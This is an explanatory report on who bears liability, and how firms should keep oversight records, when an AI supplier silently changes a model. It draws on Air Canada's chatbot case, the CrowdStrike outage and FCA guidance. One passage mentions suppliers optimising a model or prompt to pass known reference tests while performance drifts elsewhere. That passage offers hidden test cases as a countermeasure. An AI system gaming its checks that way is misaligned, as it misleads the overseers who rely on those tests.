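*Woodward v Mayor of Hastings* (1945) reached the opposite result. A schoolboy slipped on a step that a cleaner had brushed clear of snow but left icy. The court saw nothing technical in cleaning a step, so those who ran the school couldn't avoid liability by leaving the job to someone else. Parliament later adopted a similar approach for accidents on premises. An occupier may rely on a contractor if it was reasonable to do so and the occupier took reasonable steps to check that the contractor was competent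 and had done the work properly.

These cases concern physical injuries, but the distinction is useful for AI. A language model's weights are like the inside of the lift, because a lender has no practical way to inspect them and may reasonably leave them to the developer. Whether the chatbot's answer about missed payments matches the lender's own terms is more like the icy step. Any trained employee can compare the two, so the supplier's expertise hardly excuses the lender from checking.

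### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. He visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver, and its chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. In its reply, the words "bereavement fares" linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for just over C$1,600 in total, applied within a week and spent months trying to get a refund. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

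Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving somebody false information that they rely on. Because Moffatt was a customer, Air Canada had to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate and not misleading.

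Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. The airline hadn't explained why its web page deserved more trust than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another.

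Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages depended on what the bereavement fare would have been. Moffatt said an employee had quoted about C$380 each way, and the airline offered no other figure. Rivers inferred that any evidence Air Canada had would not have helped it, and accepted C$380.

#### What the case adds for AI suppliers

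A court is unlikely to sympathise with a deployer that blames its chatbot. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce similarly thinks that, under English law, a court is likely to treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. A clear warning that nobody reviews the answers would make this less likely, but consumer law limits how far a lender could rely on such a warning when giving customers information about their loans.

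The decision is much less helpful on how carefully a company must check a chatbot. Rivers considered no evidence about tests, monitoring or complaints, because Air Canada gave him no information about how the chatbot worked. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, points out that it isn't clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Nobody suggested that a supplier had changed it.

The tribunal's decisions don't bind the courts. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, with Moffatt representing himself and an employee representing the airline, and neither side had much reason to pay for an expert in a dispute over C$880. A court hearing a £2 million claim would probably want to know who built the chatbot, when somebody last tested it and what the tests showed.

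Those facts could change the result. Suppose an airline proved that its chatbot had answered 50 questions about bereavement fares correctly on the evening of 10 November, that a supplier had changed the model at midnight, and that the airline fixed the fault the next afternoon. Rivers's remark that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website suggests that the customer might still win. But he applied a test of reasonable care, and this airline could seriously argue that it had met that test, unlike an airline that admitted a fault in February and left the same answer online until June.

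### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs in the core of the Windows operating system. In July 2024, a Falcon update crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Many customers had deliberately kept their Falcon software a version or two behind the latest, but the update reached them anyway.

Falcon customers received two kinds of update. The first was new versions of the program itself. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that customers controlled these updates and could install the latest version on a few computers while keeping the rest one or two versions behind. The second kind, which CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content, was data specifying what suspicious behaviour the installed program should look for. Customers' version settings did not apply to it. CrowdStrike delivers this data in "channel files",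 and its *Technical Details* describes updates to them several times a day.

The fault had been in the program since February. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a definition file listed 21 pieces of information to compare, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm while every update allowed any value in the 21st position. On 19 July an update required a particular value there. The program tried to read the missing item, read the wrong part of the computer's memory and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes.

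CrowdStrike's tests missed the fault because the 12 automated test cases also accepted anything in the 21st position. Updates using the same feature had worked in March and April. CrowdStrike sent the July update to customers without a staged rollout, in which a few computers receive a change first. It has since introduced staged rollouts, release notes and settings that let customers decide when and where they receive these updates.

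For a firm that uses AI, pinning a model snapshot is similar to fixing the version of CrowdStrike's program. Pinning does not cover the classifiers and routing, which resemble CrowdStrike's content updates.

#### Delta's lawsuit

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike in Georgia on 25 October 2024. In its complaint, Delta (2024) put its losses at over $500 million and stated that it had not enabled automatic updates. It accused CrowdStrike of gross negligence, breach of contract, computer trespass and several other wrongs. CrowdStrike replied that Delta misunderstood how modern security works and was trying to shift the blame for a slow recovery caused by its own "antiquated" systems (Insurance Journal, 2024).

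On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed part of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to continue. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) said Delta could pursue much of the lawsuit, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reported that she had dismissed claims of intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission.

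The gross negligence claim survived, which may determine how much Delta can recover. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to cap any damages in the single-digit millions of dollars, less than 2% of Delta's stated loss, but gross negligence is a common exception to such caps. Stempel's Reuters report on the ruling quotes the judge referring to Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. At this stage, the judge had to decide only whether Delta's allegations, if true, could support a claim.

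In its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike told investors that it and Delta were still exchanging evidence. No court has yet decided whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or whether Delta should have recovered faster.

Passengers sued both CrowdStrike and Delta. CrowdStrike announced that a federal court dismissed the case against it in June 2025 because a federal law on airline services overrides such state-law claims. An appeal court agreed in May 2026. In the case against Delta, Law360's *Bajra et al v. Delta Air Lines, Inc* records that a judge let passengers pursue some previously dismissed claims in January 2026. The airline law has no equivalent for a UK lender, but a lender could easily end up in Delta's position, facing customers' claims while trying to recover its own losses from a supplier that relies on a liability cap.

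#### Updates that a customer cannot delay

CrowdStrike's content updates were routine, so a careful customer in Delta's position could perhaps have discovered that its version settings did not cover them. A firm that relies on pinning an AI model should likewise ask the supplier in writing which changes pinning does not prevent.

Many model changes may reach a lender without notice, but the lender can still delay acting on the changed tool's output. For example, it could hold AI-written letters overnight and run 20 critical test cases each morning before posting them. If an update on Monday afternoon removes a required paragraph, Tuesday's test has a good chance of catching it before Monday's letters go out. The hold delays letters by a day, which rarely matters for a complaint letter.

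A chatbot can't hold its answers overnight, so the lender could instead have it show a fixed, approved text whenever a customer asks about missed payments, or pass the question to an employee. An update to the model might still make the chatbot choose the wrong text, but the chatbot couldn't add an invented payment holiday to an approved text.

CrowdStrike's criticism of Delta's recovery matters to other customers because a court may refuse compensation for losses that a customer could reasonably have avoided afterwards, even if the supplier was at fault. A lender that has practised working without its AI tool will have smaller losses and find it easier to prove that the supplier caused them.

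The comparison with CrowdStrike is limited because everybody knew within minutes that the computers had crashed, so the customers' main job was recovery. If a silent update to a language model introduces a fault, a lender with no way to detect it would not know when to use even an excellent recovery plan.

Customers' responsibilities can also grow after an incident. In July 2024 a Falcon customer could say it had no way to delay content updates. Now that CrowdStrike offers a setting for this, a customer that never looks at it will have a weaker excuse. AI customers will be in the same position if suppliers start offering control over classifiers or routing.

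### Proving that the change caused the harm

The usual test for causation is whether the loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's breach. The borrower who skipped two payments alleges that the lender's breach was failing to check the chatbot, so she has to show that reasonable checks would have prevented her loss. She doesn't need to prove which model answered her.

Her chances depend heavily on timing. If she read the answer five minutes after the update arrived, no reasonable daily test would have helped her, so her negligence claim may fail even if the lender had never tested anything. If the chatbot had been giving the same answer for two weeks, a weekly test would probably have caught it.

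Suing the vendor is harder for the lender, because it has to show that the change caused the faulty answers. The vendor may reply that the old version made similar mistakes, and the supplier may already have deleted that version.

Suppose 2% of the chatbot's answers were wrong before the update and 5% afterwards. Out of 1,000 later answers, 50 are wrong, but about 20 would have been wrong anyway. The update accounts for the other 30, or 60%, so it is more likely than not to have caused any particular wrong answer. If the rate had risen only to 3%, the update would account for 10 out of 30, or 33%, and a claim that rested on these figures alone would fail. The error rate has to more than double before the update becomes the more likely cause, and English judges are wary of deciding an individual's case on statistics alone. A lender that has compensated all 50 borrowers is better placed, because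 it could try to recover 60% of what it paid without proving which 30 errors the update caused.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Saved answers from before and after | When the errors began | Customers may have asked different questions |
| The same test cases run on both dates | That identical questions began to get worse answers | It covers only the questions someone chose |
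| Results of automatic probes | The day on which the model changed | The change may have nothing to do with the error |
| The old version, run on another host | What it would probably have answered | The other host may use different filters or settings |
| The supplier's internal records | What the supplier changed, and when | The lender may have to sue to get them |

Experiments can supply some of the missing evidence. The Taskforce suggests simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails, according to A&O Shearman. An expert might ask both versions the borrower's question 100 times. If the old version never mentions a payment holiday and the new one mentions it in 30 answers, that is good evidence against the update, even though nobody can recreate the original conversation exactly.

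#### When the records are missing

Courts can prevent a defendant from benefiting from its own poor records. The Taskforce notes that a judge may draw inferences, or treat the claimant's evidence more generously, if the defendant's failure to keep relevant information contributed to the uncertainty. Air Canada lost the argument over the price of its bereavement fare in a similar way.

The argument is weaker if the evidence disappeared through no fault of the defendant. A lender can't preserve a supplier's model after the supplier retires it, and a judge would be unlikely to hold that against the lender. But the lender could have saved the chatbot's answers, and deleting them after a month would look much worse.

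Och makes a similar point about US litigation. Updates and retraining can make it hard to identify which system caused an injury, so version control, audit trails and records of human review can determine whether a dispute over causation ends early or proceeds to a costly exchange of evidence.

English law sometimes relaxes the "but for" test. The final Taskforce statement added an analysis of "material contribution to damage", which Mishcon de Reya describes as a rule for cases where several parties each breached a duty of care and contributed to the same harm, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The Taskforce saw no reason in principle why the rule couldn't apply to AI. The rule might help if a vendor's careless edit to the system prompt and a lender's outdated documents together produced a wrong answer, and nobody could separate their effects.

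A more generous rule comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), in which workers had developed cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Scientists couldn't identify the responsible employer, so the House of Lords accepted proof that each had materially increased the risk. The Taskforce notes that some people argue for extending this rule beyond personal injury, but courts have not done so, and a borrower claiming £240 in fees would be unwise to depend on it.

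Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a "malfunction doctrine" for the United States. If a model clearly fails to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect, the claimant could put the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The claimant would still have to prove that the malfunction caused the loss. Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. By the same reasoning, suppliers might become less willing to publish the detailed post-mortems that help customers prove what changed.

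### How the Taskforce divides responsibility

The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the AI supply chain. Where there is no contract, it thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for harm from uses that it couldn't foresee or that others hadn't tested sufficiently. Whittaker similarly says in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that careless users are likely to be liable and foundation model developers mostly are not.

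A vendor that builds a tool for one purpose is more exposed to liability. It may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that users would struggle to detect. The Taskforce also thinks a vendor may be more likely to have assumed a duty if it pushed out updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman finds this somewhat surprising, since it could discourage vendors from fixing their products, but expects the danger of leaving a known fault in place to outweigh that disincentive.

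Vendors and deployers can be caught in what A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle", where their customers hold them responsible but they may be unable to pass the loss on to the model's developer. If they do have a claim, their own contributory negligence can reduce the damages. The Taskforce's examples are a user that ignores the instructions supplied with an AI system and one that fails to step in when errors first appear. Suppose a vendor's careless update costs a lender £500,000, but the lender ignored its staff's warnings for three weeks. A court that held the lender 40% responsible would award it £300,000.

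Some organisations can be liable without having been careless. The final statement added a discussion of "non-delegable" duties, such as a hospital's duty to keep its patients safe. An NHS trust that uses a supplier's diagnostic tool could be liable for a fault in it even if the trust took all reasonable steps. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes that the trust may then seek a contribution from the supplier. The Taskforce's examples are hospitals and employers, and they don't suggest that an ordinary lender owes its borrowers such a duty. A lender can still take on a strict obligation by contract. If it promises a borrower that a particular payment will be free of charge, it has to keep that promise however carefully it monitored the chatbot.

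## What a defensible oversight record contains

A firm that took reasonable care over a supplier's model may have to prove it years later, after the supplier has retired the model and the staff who tested it have left. Its evidence will be the oversight record, the dated documents that show what the firm knew, tested, decided and did. No UK rule sets out what this record must contain for a hosted AI model. A general FCA rule requires most firms to keep orderly records that let the regulator check their compliance, and the outsourcing and model risk rules require particular documents. A firm has to infer the rest from what regulators look at when they judge a manager.

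Much of the evidence already exists in ordinary business records. According to its *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017), the FCA works out a manager's actual role from sources including minutes, emails, telephone recordings and organisational charts. An email in which a director asks why a test failed is therefore better evidence than a policy that directors should review test results. FD Capital's *Reasonable Steps Under SMCR*, a guide on a recruiter's website, argues that a manager who took all the right steps but documented none of them is much worse off than one who did the same work and wrote everything down.

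The record can protect the firm as well as the manager. Under the FCA's *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, it may not be appropriate to discipline a firm for an individual's actions if the firm can show it took all reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

The FCA's October 2026 examples came closest to listing what an oversight record should contain. They describe firms that used AI well and "kept records of consumer prompts, outputs, model versions, applied filters and escalation decisions", as quoted in Curvestone's *What is the Mills Review*, a vendor's blog post. Recording the filters is useful because a list of model versions would miss changes to them.

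A firm can take headings for its record from two general standards. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, is voluntary and covers governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, including regular, documented monitoring of third-party AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, covers the management system around AI, including event logs and suppliers, and auditors can certify firms against it. Neither standard specifies how often to test a supplier's model. A certificate shows that a firm has a process for keeping records, but a supervisor will still want to read the entries for the week when the model changed.

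### Before the tool goes live

The record should first identify the people involved. The FCA's *COCON 4.2 Specific guidance on senior manager conduct rules* calls for clearly defined responsibilities and levels of authority, and for extra care where staff report to two managers. An analyst who tests a complaints tool might easily report to managers in both technology and complaints.

| Entry | What to write down | Source, or inference |
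|---|---|---|
| Owner | The responsible senior manager, who runs the checks and who may suspend the tool | FCA guidance on the conduct rules |
| Purpose and materiality | What the tool may and may not do, and whom a mistake would harm | SS2/21 and DORA for suppliers; SS1/23 for model tiers |
| Supply chain | The vendor, host and developer, and how news of a change would reach the firm | SS2/21 and DORA for the contracts; inference for the flow of news |
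| Version and settings | Snapshot or alias, host, reasoning effort, filters and date of the system prompt | The FCA's October examples for versions and filters; inference for the rest |
| Baseline test | The cases, marking rules, results and date | SS1/23 for firms in scope; inference for others |
| Notice terms | What the firm asked for, what it got and what the supplier refused | SS2/21 and DORA for material or critical services; otherwise inference |
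| Accepted risks | The known error rate, what the firm can't check and why it went ahead | Inference from the FCA's factor on reaching a reasonable conclusion |
| Fallback | How staff would work without the tool, and when they last practised | SS2/21 and DORA for material or critical services; otherwise inference |

Addleshaw Goddard asks what happens when the senior manager who approved a tool isn't the one responsible for its later performance. The firm using the tool should record both people's names and the date on which responsibility passed from one to the other.

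If an employee is supposed to check the tool's work, the record should explain how, not just state that there is a "human in the loop". TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* advises firms to set out what that person must do, what information they receive, when they can intervene, and how the firm records and escalates their challenges. For example, an employee who sees only the complaints that a tool has flagged cannot correct the ones it missed.

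Firms are likely to leave out the accepted risks, because people dislike signing a list of a product's faults. A useful entry can be short: "The assistant missed 12 of 600 vulnerable customers in testing. Staff missed 24 of the same 600. The vendor will not promise notice of routing changes, so we will test every week." A supervisor may disagree with the decision to accept these risks, but can see that the firm compared the assistant with its staff and responded to the vendor's refusal to promise notice.

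A vendor may refuse to show its system prompt because it regards the text as a trade secret. The lender could instead ask for a hash (a short code computed from the text). If the lender recorded the hash every morning, it could tell when the vendor had edited the prompt, but not what the prompt contains.

### While the tool is in use

| Entry | What to write down | Source, or inference |
|---|---|---|
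| Scheduled tests | The date, result and name of the person who read it | SS1/23 for firms in scope; inference for others |
| Supplier notices | When each arrived, who read it and what they did | Inference from the PRA's decision on TSB |
| Alerts | Every alarm, including false ones, and why somebody closed it | Inference from the FCA's factor on dealing with issues in time |
| Complaints and outcomes | Faults, causes and results for different groups of customers | The FCA's examples on the Consumer Duty |
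| Individual responses | Time, input, output, stated version, filters and any override | The FCA's October examples; the time and overrides are inference |

A firm should save the model version shown in a response, because a change in it is a clear warning. However, the supplier reports this version and outsiders can't verify it, so an unchanged version is only weak evidence that the model hasn't changed.

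The FCA's work on the Consumer Duty shows what to count. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026) reports that the strongest firms followed issues through to resolution and included information from outsourced providers. Some weaker firms couldn't show that their figures reflected customers' experience. Financial Institutions News describes firms that spotted trends sooner because they monitored outcomes for vulnerable customers separately. An overall figure can hide a problem in this group. If a tool handles 95% of complaints correctly, the other 5% could include most of the complaints from seriously ill customers.

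The firm also needs some evidence from a source other than the AI. Jaywing warns that at the highest levels of autonomy, the same AI makes the decisions and generates the evidence that they were fair. If a model decides which customers are vulnerable and then counts how many it found, the count will look perfect even if it missed some. Experienced staff should decide which customers in the test cases are vulnerable, and the firm should store those decisions where the vendor can't change them.

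Complaints often mention illness, debt or bereavement, and data protection law doesn't allow a firm to keep personal details longer than it needs them. The oversight record can refer to complaints by reference number, with the complaints kept in a restricted system. When the firm sets the retention period, it should take account of the FCA's six-year limit for bringing a case, because the statutory minimum for some logs is much shorter.

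### After a change

| Entry | What to write down | Source, or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | When the change probably began, who noticed it, when and how | Inference from the FCA's factor on dealing with issues in time |
| People told | Names and times, including the vendor and any regulator | FCA factor on clear reporting lines; the senior managers' disclosure rule |
| Retest | Results on the same cases as the baseline test | SS1/23 for firms in scope; inference for others |
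| Decision | Whether to continue, restrict or stop, who decided and why | Inference from the FCA's factor on reaching a reasonable conclusion |
| Customers | The period reviewed, files read, people harmed and redress | Regulation Tomorrow's account of the FCA's examples |

Staff should write these entries the same day and add corrections later instead of editing the originals. The first explanation is often wrong. Staff may at first blame the firm's own documents for a problem that turns out to come from routing, and that early entry does no harm if a later one explains the correction.

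A decision to keep using the tool needs recorded reasons as much as a decision to stop. If a probe shows that the model has changed but the lender's test results are as good as before, an entry reading "No action" would look careless two years later. "Retested 600 cases, 11 missed against a baseline of 12, no restriction needed" takes ten seconds longer to write and explains why the lender kept using the tool.

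The entry on who was told should also cover the decision whether to inform the FCA. According to an FCA speech that Curvestone quotes, apparently Rusu's *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), incident reporting "must extend to significant AI failures and near-misses". "Significant" leaves room for judgement, so a firm that decides not to report a fault should write down how many customers it affected and how quickly staff caught it.

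The record also makes it easier to hand over the job. The FCA expects a departing senior manager to take reasonable steps towards an orderly transition. When one respondent objected that many managers leave on bad terms, the regulator kept the provision but said that what was reasonable would depend on the circumstances. If a firm has kept its record up to date, a new director can read it even if the old one won't help.

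### When a change should trigger reassessment

Abraham and Bucknall propose that regulators replace vague terms such as "material change" with three kinds of trigger, each creating a different duty for the supplier.

A capability trigger would require the supplier to repeat its full evaluation when a change moves the model's benchmark results by more than a set amount, significantly alters what it refuses to do, or gives it a new dangerous capability. A drift trigger would require the supplier to update its documentation when the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift beyond a calibrated threshold, whether or not they get worse. For example, the model might start to return fewer answers in the format that customers' software expects. A component trigger would require the supplier to log and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to part of the surrounding system, such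 as a prompt, classifier, tool or routing policy, whatever its effect.

A deployer can apply the capability trigger if it replaces the general benchmarks with its own test cases. A lender should check whether its complaints tool has started to give debt advice or gained access to payments, not whether it can help design a weapon. The threshold for investigating should depend on the harm. If a lender investigated only when accuracy fell by five percentage points, it would ignore a rise from 2% to 5% in the share of vulnerable customers the tool misses, even though two and a half times as many would go without help.

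The drift trigger is also practical, provided the firm first measures how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. A lender could run one of the cheap probes every day and count the outputs its software can't read. Since drift may be harmless, the sensible response is to run the lender's own test cases that day and restrict the tool only if they show a problem or the lender can't test it soon.

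Deployers will have the most trouble with the component trigger. A lender knows when its own staff edit a document the tool retrieves, and it may hear about the vendor's edits to the system prompt. It can't see when a host changes its routing or a developer changes its classifiers. Abraham and Bucknall designed this trigger as a disclosure duty for suppliers, and without that duty a deployer can apply it only to changes somebody reports. The deployer should still run its critical cases after every change it hears about, because a one-line edit to a prompt can do more damage than a new model.

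Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative and acknowledge that choosing which behaviours matter involves value judgements. They also warn that suppliers may optimise for the reference tests while the model drifts in ways the tests don't cover. This can happen on a small scale if a vendor knows a lender's 600 test complaints and adjusts the prompt until the tool passes. The lender could keep 400 cases constant for comparison, replace the other 200 over the year, and never show the vendor the answers.

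A proposed legal protection for good-faith benchmarking might require non-commercial intent, so a lender that tests a tool for its own business might not qualify. The lender would then still need permission in its contract if the supplier's terms restrict testing.

### Two lenders and the same silent update

Suppose two lenders each receive 400 complaints every working day, 100 of them from vulnerable customers. Both use the same vendor's assistant to flag these customers for a specialist team, and all other complaints go into an ordinary queue. Each lender approved the assistant on 2 March 2026, when it missed 2% of vulnerable customers. On 1 June, the model's host starts sending short complaints to a cheaper model without telling the vendor. The assistant now misses 5% of vulnerable customers, or five people a day instead of two. The version name in its responses stays the same.

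Neither lender would notice this from the number of flags. The weekly total falls from about 490 to 475, which is well within ordinary variation.

Lender A runs a test every Thursday night on 600 old complaints from customers whom staff have confirmed as vulnerable. Its approval file requires an investigation if the assistant misses 22 or more. A true error rate of 2% would trigger an investigation in fewer than one test in 100, while a rate of 5% would trigger one in more than nine tests in ten. A computer can compare the flags with the staff's decisions, so nobody has to mark letters. Lender B has not run a test since March.

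| Date (2026) | Lender A's record | Lender B's record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Missed 12 of 600; staff missed 24; investigate at 22; vendor refuses notice of routing changes | "Tool tested and performs well. Approved." |
| 5 June | Thursday's test missed 30; analyst tells the complaints director at 9.40; from 10.30 staff read every complaint | No entry |
| 9 June | Vendor says the model is unchanged; asked about routing, it traces the fault to the host's change of 1 June | No entry |
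| 12 June | Staff have reread 1,220 unflagged complaints from 1–4 June and found 20 missed customers; seven receive corrected letters and two receive refunds; director informs the FCA | Monthly report: "No issues" |
| 26 June | Vendor has the routing switched off; retest misses 13; director lifts the restriction and orders two tests a week for a month | No entry |
| 13 July | Test misses 11; no action needed | An employee emails a team leader about a bereaved customer who received a debt collection letter; no reply on file |
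| 10 August | Test misses 12; no action needed | A debt charity complains about three clients; from that afternoon staff read every complaint |
| 12 August | No entry | Vendor says the model is unchanged; nobody asks about routing |

Over four working days, the assistant missed about 20 of Lender A's vulnerable customers. It would probably have missed eight at the old error rate, so the change affected about 12 people. Over ten weeks at Lender B, the assistant missed about 250 customers, about 150 of them because of the change.

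Lender B also has a much larger review to do. It doesn't know when the fault began, so it has to go back to 2 March, the last date on which it has any evidence that the assistant worked. It must therefore read about 33,700 unflagged complaints, which at three minutes each takes almost 1,700 hours, compared with 61 hours at Lender A. If Lender B had known that the change happened on 1 June, it could have saved more than 900 of those hours.

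#### What each director could tell the FCA

Lender A's director could show that the firm knew about the 2% error rate, had chosen a threshold in advance and restricted the tool within an hour of hearing the result. The director also didn't accept the vendor's first answer. A supervisor might still ask why the test ran only weekly even though a computer marked it. A test on Monday night would probably have limited the damage to one day and spared about nine people. The director could reply that weekly testing was a reasonable choice, but would be wise to start testing every night.

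Lender B's director could truthfully say that the supplier gave no notice, the version name didn't change and the number of flags looked normal. The director was also right to have staff read every complaint on the afternoon of the charity's call. The FCA would have to prove that a reasonable manager would have done more before then. That would probably not be difficult, because 100 vulnerable customers were complaining every day and a cheap test was available.

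The email of 13 July makes the director's position worse, even if the director never saw it. Either the team leader ignored a warning about a vulnerable customer, or staff had no clear way to report one. Over the next four weeks, the change caused the assistant to miss about 60 more people.

A record alone would not have protected Lender B's director. If the lender had run the same test and filed the result of 30 without reading it, the record would have proved that the lender had the information and did nothing.

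### Objections to keeping such a record

#### Paperwork without control

A firm can fill in every entry in the record and still have nobody who would stop a faulty tool. The record is little help if emails show that the named owner never opened it. A draft text on Ireland's equivalent of the senior managers regime, reproduced by Better Regulation, calls responsibility "a matter of substance, not form" and allows the regulator to look beyond a firm's responsibility maps.

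A drill is an inexpensive way to test whether the record reflects real control. Twice a year, the firm could run the weekly test with a deliberately weakened prompt, away from real customers, and time how long someone with authority takes to respond. If the alert stays unread for three days, the firm has found a serious fault.

A firm should also commit in its procedures only to what it will do. The FCA considers, among other factors, whether the manager took reasonable steps to follow the firm's procedures, where these were appropriate. If staff run tests once a week, a policy that requires nightly tests is worse than one that requires weekly tests.

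#### Hindsight

An ambiguous warning looks obvious after a fault. The legal test compares the manager with a competent one "at that time", and respondents to the FCA's consultation welcomed its approach of not applying standards retrospectively. An earlier finding against the firm also doesn't bind a manager who wasn't a party to those proceedings. Despite these protections, an investigator will still know that the fault occurred.

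Dated entries show what the manager could see at the time. False alarms are especially useful to keep. Suppose a probe raised 40 alarms in a year, and staff tested the tool each time and found nothing wrong until the 40th. If they took a day to investigate that one, the director can use the earlier entries to show why nobody treated it as an emergency. If the firm had deleted its false alarms, the record would contain only the real one, and the day's delay would look much worse.

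#### Candid notes in litigation

In English litigation, a party usually has to disclose relevant documents that damage its own case. A note that the assistant misses 2% of vulnerable customers would help a borrower's lawyer, so some lawyers may prefer managers to write less.

The firm can reduce this risk without hiding anything by recording facts, decisions and reasons in its notes and leaving out guesses about blame. An entry such as "Missed 30 of 600, cause unknown, staff reading all complaints from 10.30" is candid and reflects well on the firm. Confidential requests for legal advice should go in a separate file, because legal privilege normally protects them from disclosure to both the borrower and the FCA. Copying in a lawyer doesn't make routine test results privileged.

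Writing nothing is riskier, because the FCA can interview staff and a court may draw its own conclusions from missing records. If an honest note would show that the firm has known about the issue for months and done nothing, the firm should deal with the delay before the wording of the note.

#### The cost for small firms

Walker Morris' *The Duty of Responsibility and demonstrating reasonable steps* points out that what is reasonable depends partly on a firm's size, so a small firm doesn't need Lender A's system, but it can't ignore oversight. In *Why The Mills Review is the AI starting pistol for brokers*, Knowles warns insurance brokers that the real issue is whether a firm can show evidence of how it governs AI, not the absence of new rules.

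A credit union that receives eight complaints a week, two of them from vulnerable customers, would need almost six years to collect 600 test cases involving vulnerable customers. It could instead have an employee read every complaint, which would take 24 minutes a week, and use the assistant only to suggest vulnerable customers the employee may have missed. A silent update might make those suggestions less useful, but no customer would depend on the assistant alone. The record could consist of the employee's initials on each complaint and a sentence explaining this arrangement.

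### A minimum record for low-stakes tools

For a tool that sorts incoming post or summarises documents for staff, one page and a running log should be enough. This is an inference from proportionality, as no UK regulator has published a minimum. The page would contain:

- what the tool does, what staff must not use it for, and who is responsible for it
- the vendor's name, and the model version if the vendor will disclose it
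- 20 test cases, with the expected answers and dated results
- who can switch the tool off, and how staff would work without it

The log should have a dated entry for every supplier notice, fault, test and decision. Testing twenty cases every three months takes four hours a year if an employee spends three minutes on each. Twenty cases are too few to reveal a rise in errors from 2% to 5%, so the firm should rely on a test this small only where staff would notice and correct most mistakes during their normal work.

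A low-stakes tool can become a high-stakes one without a new purchase. The Mills Review, as TLT summarises it, considered the senior managers regime robust where people operate an AI tool, work alongside it or take its recommendations. It expected accountability to come under pressure once people mainly approve what the AI prepares or observe it acting within agreed limits, partly because models drift. A firm should move to the full record when staff start to approve the tool's work without redoing it, or when the tool begins to act by itself.

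Potential harm matters as well as autonomy. The lenders' assistant only sorted complaints, and people wrote the replies. But nobody looked for signs of vulnerability in the complaints it had not flagged, so for those customers the assistant's decision was final. Before choosing the one-page version, a manager should check what happens to the cases the tool leaves out.
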